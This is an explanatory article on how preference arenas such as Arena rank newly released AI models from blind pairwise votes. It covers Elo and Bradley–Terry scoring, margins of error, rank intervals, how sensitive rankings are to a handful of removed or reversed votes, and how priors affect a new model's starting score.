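# Rating newly released AI models fairly in pairwise human preference leaderboards

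## How does a preference arena give a new model a score?

A preference arena is a website that uses visitors' votes to rank AI models on a leaderboard. Each visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one they prefer. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also test these systems on fixed sets of questions with known answers, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that such questions can leak into a model's training data, and that many requests people make of chatbots have no single right answer. Asking people which answer they prefer avoids both problems, but makes the rankings depend on the people who vote.

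The largest preference arena is Arena, at arena.ai. According to Arena (2026), its text chat leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. A newly released model enters the leaderboard with few votes and is ranked alongside models that have tens of thousands.

Older writing about the site uses other names for it. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it as Chatbot Arena in late April 2023. About a week later, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published the first leaderboard in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). It ranked nine models using 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B in first place. The project moved to its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It then became a company called LMArena, which changed its name to Arena in January 2026.

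### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor writes a prompt, and the platform picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for several turns before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, describes four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. LMSYS added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after launch. The visitor learns which models wrote the answers only after voting. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the same sequence today, with a new pair of models after each vote.

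Hiding the models' names matters a great deal for a new model, because a famous developer's reputation could otherwise influence votes. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count towards the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some visitors try to identify the hidden models by asking questions such as "What is your name?" Arena filters out those conversations, which account for less than 4% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

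Some votes now come from visitors who did not set out to compare models. Since March 2026, Arena has converted 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. In these battles, the visitor picks A, picks B or skips, and Arena discards the skips. Arena found that visitors favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores on its text leaderboard and others.

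A preference arena asks visitors to compare two answers rather than give each a mark out of ten. Chiang and colleagues explain that a site with a huge and changing crowd can't hold everyone to the same marking scheme. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. The drawback is that scores built from comparisons are purely relative. If every model on the site improved by the same amount, no score would need to change.

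### Why counting wins goes wrong

Ranking models by their share of battles won doesn't work on a site where models arrive at different times and meet different opponents. It would work if every model played every other equally often, as teams do in some leagues.

Take two established models, Oak and Ash, and a new model, Elm (all invented, as are the votes):

| Pair | Battles | Votes |
|---|---|---|
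| Oak against Ash | 1,000 | Oak 800, Ash 200 |
| Elm against Oak | 200 | Elm 120, Oak 80 |
| Elm against Ash | 70 | Elm 60, Ash 10 |

Oak has won 880 of its 1,200 battles (73%), and Elm has won 180 of 270 (67%). Elm beats Oak head to head and beats Ash more often than Oak does. Oak still has the higher win rate because it fought many of its battles against a weak opponent, while Elm fought most of its battles against Oak. A fair method has to give more credit for beating a strong model than for beating a weak one, so it has to estimate the strengths of all the models at once.

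### The first method: Elo

Chess solved a version of this problem decades ago with the Elo system, and Zheng and colleagues adopted it for the first leaderboard. Every player has a rating. Before a game, the two ratings imply a prediction:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

E is the player's expected result, on a scale where a win counts 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or about 0.91. After the game the rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

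new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the actual result, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. A model gains many points for beating a much higher-rated opponent and almost none for beating a much lower-rated one.

Zheng and colleagues wanted a system that could place a new model after relatively few votes, and a large K lets a newcomer climb quickly. But it also gives recent votes more weight, so the final rating depends on the order in which the votes came in. Suppose a new model and its only opponent both start at 1,000, K is 32, and the new model wins five battles and loses five. It finishes at 975 if the wins come first and at 1,025 if the losses do.

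This is arguably useful for rating chess players, because someone who lost five games in January and won five in June has probably improved. But an unmodified language model doesn't improve between its first battle and its tenth, so the 50 points are noise.

*Chatbot Arena*, an LMSYS update on the rating system, describes how the team tried to fix the instability. They first tuned K, then settled on shuffling the whole vote record into 1,000 random orders and computing Elo ratings for each. This gave steady scores. But the team also used the spread across the shuffles to report each score's uncertainty, and the resulting ranges were too wide because they included variation from the Elo procedure itself.

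### The present method: Bradley–Terry

In December 2023 LMSYS replaced Elo with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Its formula for the chance that model i beats model j is the same curve:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

Elo updates ratings after each vote, while the Bradley–Terry method uses all the votes together. It assumes each model's strength is fixed but unknown, and finds the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. The order of the votes therefore doesn't affect the result. These strengths, expressed on this 400-point scale, are the Arena scores.

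The fit is a logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of data, with +1 in the column of the model on the left, −1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. The computer then searches for the coefficients that minimise what Chiang and colleagues call the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows with the probability the regression gave to the wrong winner. Those coefficients are the models' strengths in natural-logarithm units, and multiplying them by about 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) converts them to Arena's scale. Because the formula uses only differences between strengths, the scale also has to be set by fixing one model's score or adding a constant.

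We can fit the invented votes above by hand. Elm beats Oak by odds of 3 to 2, which is a gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or 70 points. Oak beats Ash by 4 to 1, which is 241 points. Elm should therefore score 311 points above Ash, which corresponds to odds of 6 to 1 and matches the 60 votes to 10 in the table. If we fix Oak at 1,400, Elm scores 1,470 and Ash 1,159. Elm now ranks first, whereas Oak ranked first by win rate.

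Real votes are not this consistent. Suppose Elm had won only 50 of its 70 battles with Ash. That result implies a lead of 159 points over Ash, while Elm's and Ash's results against Oak still imply 311. No set of three scores can match both, so the best fit falls in between, with Elm at 1,442, Ash at 1,168 and Oak still fixed at 1,400. These scores predict that Elm beats Oak 56% of the time, compared with 60% in the actual votes, and beats Ash 83% of the time, compared with 71%. The best fit always gives each model as many predicted wins in total as it actually had, which is 170 for Elm.

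On the real leaderboard, as in this small example, the same votes move a model's score less when it has many other battles. Reversing ten votes lowered Elm's score by 28 points but moved Ash's by only 9, because Ash also had a thousand battles against Oak. The compromise in both cases also assumes that each model has one strength, which it brings to every battle. If Elm has a particular weakness against Ash, perhaps because Ash's writing style exposes Elm's faults, a single number can't express it. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong, but note that the scores remain statistically well behaved provided the error calculation doesn't assume the formula is correct. The scores are then the best one-number summary of the votes, though they may be some way off for a particular pair.

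The formula predicts a nearly even split of votes between two models with similar scores. On 22 November the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1,527 points and the runner-up had 1,520. A 7-point lead predicts that the leader wins about 51 of every 100 battles between the two. A 100-point lead would predict 64 wins.

### Why LMSYS switched, and what it gave up

LMSYS gave two reasons for the change, both about how rating language models differs from rating chess players. First, Arena holds the complete record of every battle and can recompute all ratings centrally, whereas chess federations need a rating that anyone can update locally after a tournament. Second, most models on the site at the time did not change as chess players do, because their developers had published fixed weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo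 Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that if models have true, fixed strengths, the all-at-once estimate converges on them as votes accumulate, while the one-at-a-time Elo rating never does.

The case for the switch seems clear on those grounds, but it turns the assumption of fixed strength into a requirement. Models available only through a company's servers may change without notice, so LMSYS tied entries to dated versions where it could. It had been pooling votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, from March and June 2023. Once separated, the older version scored 1,201 and the newer 1,152. People may have preferred the older version, but it had also left the site when the newer one arrived, so its votes came from different people and it had never been compared with the models added that summer. LMSYS put it back into battles, and its results held up after 1,000 new votes.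 A Bradley–Terry fit couldn't have settled the question without those votes, because it treats a vote from May and a vote from November as evidence about the same contest.

### From first vote to public listing

Arena's listing policy governs when a score becomes public, and it exists in two versions that agree on most points. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) is dated 30 April 2026. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* is undated but is almost certainly the later version and the one in force. It includes rules for "agent mode", and Arena opened its leaderboard for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) only on 4 June 2026.

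To qualify, a model must come from its original developer and be available to the public worldwide. The developer can publish the weights, sell access through an API (which lets other people's software use the model), or offer the model in a product such as the Gemini app. Arena adds the model to battles, tells the community, and lists the model once its score settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. Once this process has begun, Arena will publish the score even if the developer objects. The developer must keep the model's API open for 30 days after launch, or Arena takes the model off the list.

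A model goes through this process separately for each leaderboard. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared on the web-development board on 5 September 2026, the agent board on 8 September and the text board on 11 September.

Extra battles would help a new model's score settle sooner, and Arena has said that it shows new models and the best models more often than others. The April policy repeated this, but the later policy states only that the chance of being picked is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and the visitors' experience. Arena may still give new models extra battles, but it no longer commits to doing so. In either case, it weights the votes when fitting the scores to offset uneven exposure. The April policy also allowed a developer to choose a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that shapes a model's answers, but the later policy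 no longer includes that permission.

Many models have already been tested on the site before this process starts. Developers can enter one or more variants of an unreleased model under code names. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant unless the developer withdraws it. Arena then reports the result privately and removes the variant. Unlike with a public model, the developer sees the score first and can choose not to release the model that earned it.

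If the developer releases the model, Arena may list it using the votes it collected under the code name. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked such a score "preliminary" until the model receives enough fresh votes after release. It had proposed a similar label, "provisional", earlier that year in reply to critics who argued that private testing favoured large companies. That label would have applied until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, and only if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel. The rule Arena adopted is broader, because it covers any model tested anonymously before release. But Arena hasn't published how many votes are enough, so when the label disappears, readers can't tell how many new votes the score is based on.

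A model can also get onto the leaderboard before its official release. The developer must offer it in Arena's own chat and announce publicly that general release will follow within two weeks of the score. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the release slips or the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. The score stays preliminary until the official release. These conditions are sensible, but the written confirmation requires a good deal of trust in the developer, because Arena doesn't explain in its policy how it would detect a difference.

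### What a fair score would look like

"Fair" can mean many things here, including equal access to testing or a crowd that resembles the general public. A narrower meaning is easier to check. If exactly the same model were entered into the arena many times, its score would vary a little depending on which visitors and prompts it happened to get, but the average over all those entries, called the expected score, shouldn't depend on three things.

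A model's score shouldn't depend on who made it. Hiding model names from voters removes much of this dependence, but not all of it. Arena found that models had an advantage when they came from the same company as the model in the preceding chat, even though voters couldn't see the names. A developer may also gain an advantage by testing many private variants and releasing the top scorer, even if every vote is blind.

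A model's score shouldn't depend on when it entered the arena. Two identical models measured against the same rivals should get the same score, even if one enters in March and the other in September. The two GPT-4 versions show how hard this can be to establish afterward.

A model's score also shouldn't depend on which battles it was assigned. Raw win rates do, as Oak's record showed. A Bradley–Terry fit removes this dependence if each model has one fixed strength, as the fit assumes. The further that assumption is from true, the more the score may depend on the battles.

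The last requirement is an accurate margin of error. Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score, a range that allows for chance in which votes happened to come in. In one recent table, Arena gave the leader 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, on 4,273 votes, while an older model with 84,375 votes had a margin of only 3. A wide margin is fair to a new model because it reflects how uncertain the score still is. For a 95% interval to be accurate, 95 of every 100 such ranges must contain the true score. Chiang and colleagues define the true score as the one the fit would reach with unlimited votes and every pair of models meeting equally often. By that standard, the ranges for LMSYS's shuffled Elo ratings were too wide. An interval that is too narrow does more damage, because it makes a lucky start look like an established lead.

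## How precisely can a few thousand votes place a new model?

A new model's margin of error depends mostly on how many votes the model has received. Suppose the model meets only opponents whose scores are almost exactly right, and that it is about as strong as they are. Each decisive vote (one that names a winner) is then like a coin toss. Over n such votes, the model's share of wins will typically miss the true share by about 0.5/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 votes.

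Near an even match, one percentage point of wins is worth about 6.95 points on the Arena scale. This gives the standard error, the typical size of a score's chance error:

standard error ≈ 695 × 0.5/√n ≈ 347/√n

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, or about ±21.5 points after 1,000 votes and ±7 after 10,000. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many.

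Arena may list a model once it has 1,000 votes, and 21 points span many places near the top of the text leaderboard. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the second-placed model at 1,520 points, the tenth at 1,501 and the thirtieth at 1,482 for the week of 16–22 November 2026. A new model with 1,501 points after 1,000 votes could plausibly belong in any of those places.

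### From resampling to a formula

Until July 2025, Arena computed its confidence intervals with a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It fits scores to the new set, then repeats the procedure many times. A model's confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of its scores. The method is sound but slow, because each repetition refits the entire leaderboard.

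On 23 July 2025, Arena switched to a closed-form equation, which gives the interval in a single calculation. The equation comes from the central limit theorem for M-estimators, which covers estimates that minimise a total penalty, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Arena found that the equation gave nearly identical intervals to the earlier method with much less computation.

For one new model facing opponents of known strength, the equation is short:

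variance = Σ(S − p)² / (Σ p(1 − p))²

S is the result of a battle (1, ½ or 0), p is the result predicted from the scores, and each sum runs over all the model's battles. The square root of the variance, multiplied by 173.7, is the standard error in Arena points. For n coin-toss battles, the numerator is n/4 and the denominator is (n/4)², so the variance is 4/n and the standard error is 347/√n, as before.

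The equation also covers ties and lopsided battles, which the coin-toss version ignores. When two equal models tie, S and p are both ½, so the tie adds nothing to the numerator but adds ¼ to the sum in the denominator, which narrows the interval. Lopsided battles widen the interval because p(1 − p) shrinks as the outcome becomes easier to predict. Against opponents 200 points weaker, a model needs 37% more votes to reach the same precision than against equal opponents.

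A new model that is far better than its rivals has this problem from the start. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered the web-development leaderboard in early September 2026, IT之家 listed it at 1,797 points from 1,199 votes, more than 100 points above third place. The coin-toss formula gives a margin of ±20 for that many votes, but the published margin was ±24.

### How the formula compares with Arena's own margins

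Arena also publishes its text leaderboard with ties left out, which allows a direct check. These are Arena's figures for five of the top six models in mid-November 2026, next to the coin-toss formula:

| Decisive votes | Formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3,309 | ±11.8 | ±13 |
| 9,426 | ±7.0 | ±8 |
| 15,792 | ±5.4 | ±7 |
| 34,368 | ±3.7 | ±5 |
| 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |

The formula works well for the newest model, which has 3,309 votes, but its relative error grows as votes accumulate. It assumes that opponents' scores are exact, but they have errors that carry over into the score of any model they face. More votes for the new model don't remove this source of error. The formula also assumes that every battle is evenly matched, which isn't the case. Arena also found that its weighting for uneven exposure widens the intervals.

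The ordinary leaderboard includes ties, which make up about a quarter of the votes. Including them reduced the mid-November leader's margin of error from ±13 to ±10. But ties also pull scores together, and the leader's advantage over the eighth-placed model fell from 31 points to 25, so the ranking was about equally certain either way.

If a quarter of all votes are ties, the 95% margin for a new model is roughly 590 divided by the square root of its total votes. For small samples, this rule gives results close to the leaderboards' margins. On the September coding leaderboard, a model with 935 votes had a margin of ±20, and the rule gives ±19. On another Arena leaderboard, a model with 605 votes had a margin of ±25, and the rule gives ±24.

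### How many votes it takes to separate two models

A model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of decisive battles against the other model. Distinguishing that from an even split requires a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points on the win share, which takes about 4,600 direct battles between the two. Even then, a real 10-point lead would reach statistical significance only half the time, because chance is as likely to make the observed lead smaller as larger. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many battles.

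| True gap | Better model's share of wins | Battles for bare significance | Battles for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 20 points | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 5 points | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |

On a site with hundreds of models, any two seldom meet thousands of times, so most of the evidence for comparing them comes from battles with other opponents. If two new models never meet and each fights only well-measured opponents, both scores have errors, and detecting a 10-point difference between the models takes about 9,300 battles for each, or 18,500 in total. A direct battle is worth four of these because it provides evidence about both models at once and involves no third model.

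Comparing a new model with an old one is easier when the old model has tens of thousands of votes. The old model's score is then nearly fixed, so the new model needs only about 4,600 decisive votes, regardless of which models it is matched against.

### A new entrant in the top ten

Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined the text leaderboard in the week of 16–22 November, in third place with 1,513 points, a margin of ±9 and 5,555 votes. Its vote count is typical of a recent entrant near the top. The table compares Gemini 4 Neon with the other nine models in the top ten. The last column gives the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squared published margins.

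| Rival | Score | Votes | Neon's lead | Margin on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ±10 | 4,262 | −14 | ±13.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ±5 | 27,193 | −7 | ±10.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 1,511 ±6 | 16,158 | +2 | ±10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,506 ±6 | 18,286 | +7 | ±10.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,504 ±4 | 45,315 | +9 | ±9.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,503 ±9 | 5,216 | +10 | ±12.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 ±3 | 84,188 | +10 | ±9.5 |
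| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,503 ±5 | 22,408 | +10 | ±10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ±4 | 64,074 | +12 | ±9.8 |

Only three of the nine gaps exceed their margins, so the other six comparisons are undecided. Neon appears to be worse than Carbon and better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but two of those three gaps exceed their margins by so little that rounding could account for it. Neon, in third place among these ten models, could therefore rank anywhere from second to eighth.

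The same 10-point lead is significant against Opus 4.6, which has 84,188 votes, but not against Fable 5.2, which entered in the same week as Neon. Two new models are the hardest pair to separate, and often the pair people most want to compare.

This calculation treats the errors in the two scores as independent, which is only approximately true because all the scores come from a single fit and share some of their error. If every score is a few points too high, for example, the differences between them are unaffected. The true margins on the differences may therefore be a little smaller than those in the table.

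### The rank spread

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position by score, and no two models share one. In the last week of November, IT之家 reported Gemini 4 Neon (this time at a higher reasoning setting) and Meta's Muse Wonder in third and fourth place, with 1,512 points each. IT之家 put Neon's third place in its headline, though it noted in the article that the two were effectively tied.

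The second kind is the rank spread, which gives the best and worst rank a model could have:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Arena calculates each model's best and worst ranks from the ends of the models' confidence intervals. For the best rank, it assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval and that every other model's is at the bottom of its own. For the worst rank, it assumes the reverse.

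For example, Gemini 4 Carbon entered at the top in the week of 9–15 November with a score of 1,526 ±10, an interval from 1,516 to 1,536. No other model's lower limit was above 1,536, so Carbon's best rank was 1. Two models had upper limits above 1,516, Gemini 4 Argon (1,527) and Muse Wonder (1,517), so its worst rank was 3. The fourth-placed model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an upper limit of 1,513. Arena therefore published a spread of 1 to 3 for Carbon. If Muse Wonder's upper limit had been one point lower, the spread would have been 1 to 2.

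A week later, Neon had two models above it and an interval from 1,504 to 1,522. That interval overlapped those of the other nine models in the top ten, so Neon could have been anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

That range is wider than the second to eighth found by testing the differences one by one, because the rank spread separates two models only if their intervals don't overlap. The intervals for Neon and Opus 4.7 overlap by one point, so their order counts as unsettled, although the 12-point difference between them is larger than its own 9.8-point margin. For the order to be wrong, chance would have to push the two ratings in opposite directions, which is less likely than chance pushing either one alone. For two models with equal margins, requiring that the intervals don't overlap cuts the chance of a false separation from 5% to about 0.6%.

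### Reading hundreds of intervals at once

Arena's rule is stricter than necessary for a single pair, but readers compare many models at once. With 427 models on the text board, about 21 of the 95% intervals should miss the true score even if Arena calculates them all perfectly. To have a 95% chance that none misses, Arena would have to make every interval about twice as wide. The board also contains 90,951 possible pairs, so even a 0.6% rate could produce many false separations.

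Top scores need particular caution because a lucky score is more likely to end up there than an unlucky one. In September, GPT-6 Astra was first on the web-development board with 1,797 points and a stated margin of ±24. By 22 November, it had 9,391 votes and its score had fallen 33 points to 1,764. Part of this may be a shift in the whole scale, since Kimi K3 fell by 15 points and one version of Qwen 3.8 Max by 12 over the same weeks. A first score can also hold up well, as Claude Fable 5.1's did on the text board, where it had 1,504 points after 2,906 votes and 1,503 after 22,408.

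Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for making many comparisons at once, ranks the results by strength and applies the strictest threshold to the strongest. With nine comparisons, the strongest result must have less than a 0.56% probability of arising by chance (5% divided by nine), the next less than 0.63% (5% divided by eight), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Neon's strongest result, its lead over Opus 4.7, has a probability of about 1.7% and fails the first test. None of the nine comparisons is therefore statistically significant after the correction, and Neon's possible range within the top ten goes back to first to tenth. Arena's overlap rule gave the same range, though it makes no explicit allowance for the number of comparisons.

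Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, build intervals for ranks directly from the differences between models' scores. They simulate the errors in the fit many times and record the largest error among all the differences each time. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces the usual 1.96. A model's best rank is one more than the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number it clearly beats. Errors that all the scores share cancel out because the method uses differences.

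The method has two versions. A marginal interval covers the rank of one chosen model, so it only has to allow for comparisons involving that model. Someone deciding whether a new model belongs in the top five needs only this interval. Simultaneous intervals cover every model's rank at once and are wider. They are right for a reader who scans the whole leaderboard and picks out whichever models look interesting.

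Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten well-known models in a public set of about 140,000 Arena votes, letting each model's strength vary with the type of prompt. For problem-solving prompts, eight of the ten models could have ranked first, and the rank interval for Amazon's Nova Pro ran from 1 to 10. But for prompts that made specific demands, Grok-4's interval contained only first place.

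These intervals are wider than they would be for an overall leaderboard, because the method estimates eleven numbers for each model instead of one. The Grok-4 result also calls for some caution because it rests on one of 100 marginal intervals (ten models on ten kinds of prompt). The 95% guarantee applies to each interval separately, so several of the 100 may miss the true value.

### What counts as one observation

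All of these calculations depend on n, which is not always the number of votes. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), by Neuhof and Benjamini, shows how much the choice of n can matter. Their data come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, not human votes. They compared 15 models on 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 prompt wordings. They built rank intervals from pairwise tests with Holm's correction, counting the observations in different ways.

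When Neuhof and Benjamini treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had 570,000 of them, and every rank interval shrank to a single place. When they used each model's average on a subject as one observation, each model had only 57, the intervals overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. The scores were identical in both analyses. The first describes how the models rank on exactly these questions, while the second also allows for the chance that other subjects would have favoured other models. Most of the uncertainty came from the subjects. Using the 100 prompt wordings as the observations gave nearly the same narrow intervals as using every answer, even after the wordings were cut to 57 to match the number of subjects.

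On a preference arena, the natural equivalent of a subject is a person. Someone who likes short, blunt answers will probably like them in every battle, so ten votes from that person contain less information than one vote from each of ten people. If each person casts m votes on a model and those votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 1,000 people each cast five votes on a new model, and votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1.8 times what you would get by treating all the votes as independent, so a margin of error of ±9 should be ±12.

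The figures in that example are invented, and the real effect on a new model may well be smaller. Arena draws opponents from a large pool, so an occasional visitor won't meet the same new model often, but frequent visitors will. One long conversation can also produce several comparisons of the same two models. Avelar Menendez and colleagues split such conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, which probably makes their intervals somewhat too narrow.

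The usual remedy is to resample people instead of votes, so that all of one person's votes enter or leave the bootstrap sample together. A platform can do this only if it can recognise the same person across visits. Arena handles a related problem, repeated prompts, by limiting how many votes it keeps on the most common ones, which removes around 10% of all votes.

Neuhof and Benjamini also note that a difference can be statistically clear and still too small to matter. They suggest choosing a margin of indifference in advance (two percentage points of accuracy, in their example) and ranking one model above another only if the gap is demonstrably larger. On Arena's scale, a 5-point lead means winning 50.7% of battles. A few years of voting could establish such a lead, but few users would notice it.

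### Removing a handful of votes

Confidence intervals account only for chance. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examine a worst case instead in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asking how few votes would have to be removed to change the ranking.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues start with pairs of models whose scores are close and estimate how far each vote pushes the two scores apart. They remove the votes with the largest effect, refit all the scores and check whether the order has changed. This check ensures that every reversal they report is real, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes whose removal would also reverse the order.

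Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed the leader. In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, that version overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Much of this sensitivity to removed votes follows from the formula at the start of this section. Removing one win in an even battle lowers a model's score by about 347/n points, and removing an upset can shift it by up to twice as much. Since the standard error is 347/√n, removing √n well-chosen votes moves a score by one standard error. For a model with 5,000 votes, that is 71 votes, which is less than 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on today's text leaderboard but 1.4% of the votes in the model's own battles. When removing two votes can swap first and second place,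 the two models were almost exactly level, which a confidence interval would also have shown.

The finding also matters for rankings that already take intervals into account. Huang and colleagues found arenas where one model was the sole leader by its confidence interval but lost that status after they removed a small fraction of the votes. Using intervals reduces the number of close calls, but any rule with a threshold will have some models near it.

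MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much sturdier. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 comparisons. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the questions explain the difference. They may help, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the gaps between models tend to be larger when there are fewer of them. In NBA data, the same method reversed the top two teams by removing 17 of 109,892 games. A close contest at the top is therefore enough to make a ranking fragile, even without careless voters.

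Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extend the method from removing votes to adding and reversing them. Adding and reversing also show what planted votes might achieve. The table gives the smallest number of changes that each team found would replace the leader:

| Data | Votes or games | Removals (Huang and colleagues) | Removals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
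|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Reversing a vote should have about the same effect as removing two, and most rows fit that pattern, but WebDev Arena's row shows 12 reversals and 179 removals. If 12 reversals are enough, around 24 removals should be too, and Huang and colleagues needed only 18. The search that produced 179 probably missed the best votes to remove, so all of these numbers are better read as upper limits on the minimum number of votes needed.

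Oyarhoseini and colleagues then looked for changes that would both swap the models on either side of a cut-off and completely separate their confidence intervals. They tested one cut-off in each data set, such as 22nd place in the human Chatbot Arena votes. Doing both took 13 times as many changes on average as the swap alone. At 22nd place, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19, still a tiny share of the data.

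The ranking as a whole was far more stable than any single place in it. In the human Chatbot Arena votes, reversing 30 carefully chosen votes changed the order of only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models. Thirty random changes had almost no effect. Ordinary chance variation is much more like the random changes than the chosen ones, which is a good reason not to treat the worst-case numbers as a forecast of how often rankings will flip.

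Removing an entire model changed the rankings more. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the human Chatbot Arena votes, along with the 6.2% of battles that involved it, 28 other models changed rank. One moved ten places, and there were five changes to the membership of the top ten. A leaderboard that discards votes involving retired models could therefore change the ranks of the remaining models, including a new model that has not itself changed. Arena avoids the most direct form of this problem by keeping battles against delisted models in its calculations. Since August 2025, it has also included those battles in the vote totals shown beside each score.

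## How should a new model's starting score and first opponents be chosen?

A new model that has won every battle has no finite Bradley–Terry score. Suppose it wins its first ten battles, all against a model fixed at 1,400 points. If its own score is 1,800, the formula gives ten straight wins a probability of 39%. At 2,200 the probability is 91%, and at 2,600 it is 99%. The probability keeps rising with the score, so no score fits the votes best. Similarly, for a model that has lost every battle, a lower score always fits better.

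A single loss or tie makes the score finite, and a model with the 1,000 votes that Arena requires almost certainly has one. But the score can still be infinite in a narrow category with few votes. The gap between a group of models and the rest can also be infinite, for example if two new models have beaten each other but neither has lost to or tied with any other model.

A finite score can still be too imprecise to be of much use. If a new model wins nine comparisons and loses one against the same opponent, its estimated score is 382 points higher than the opponent's, with a margin of error of about ±360.

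### What a prior does, and whom it favours

The usual solution is a prior, an assumption made before any votes arrive about which scores are plausible. The fitted score then balances the votes against the prior, so it stays finite even if a model wins every battle. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* gives each competitor's strength a bell-curve prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, which is 174 points on Arena's scale. With that prior, a model that wins every battle against an average opponent scores 70 points above average after one win, 284 after ten and 584 after a hundred.

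Penalizing each score in proportion to its square gives the same result as a bell-curve prior. Angelopoulos and colleagues include a penalty on the size of the scores in their version of Arena's regression, though they allow its strength to be zero. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source package behind the leaderboard, mentions no prior or penalty.

A prior pulls every score toward its centre, so it helps weak new models and hurts strong ones. The table shows roughly how many points a prior takes from a model that is really 200 points above the centre, if its opponents are about as strong as it is:

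| Votes | Prior with a standard deviation of 174 points | Prior with a standard deviation of 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33 | 141 |
| 100 | 8 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 9 |

By the time Arena lists a model, the wide prior is harmless, but the narrow one would still rank a strong newcomer several places too low near the top of the text leaderboard.

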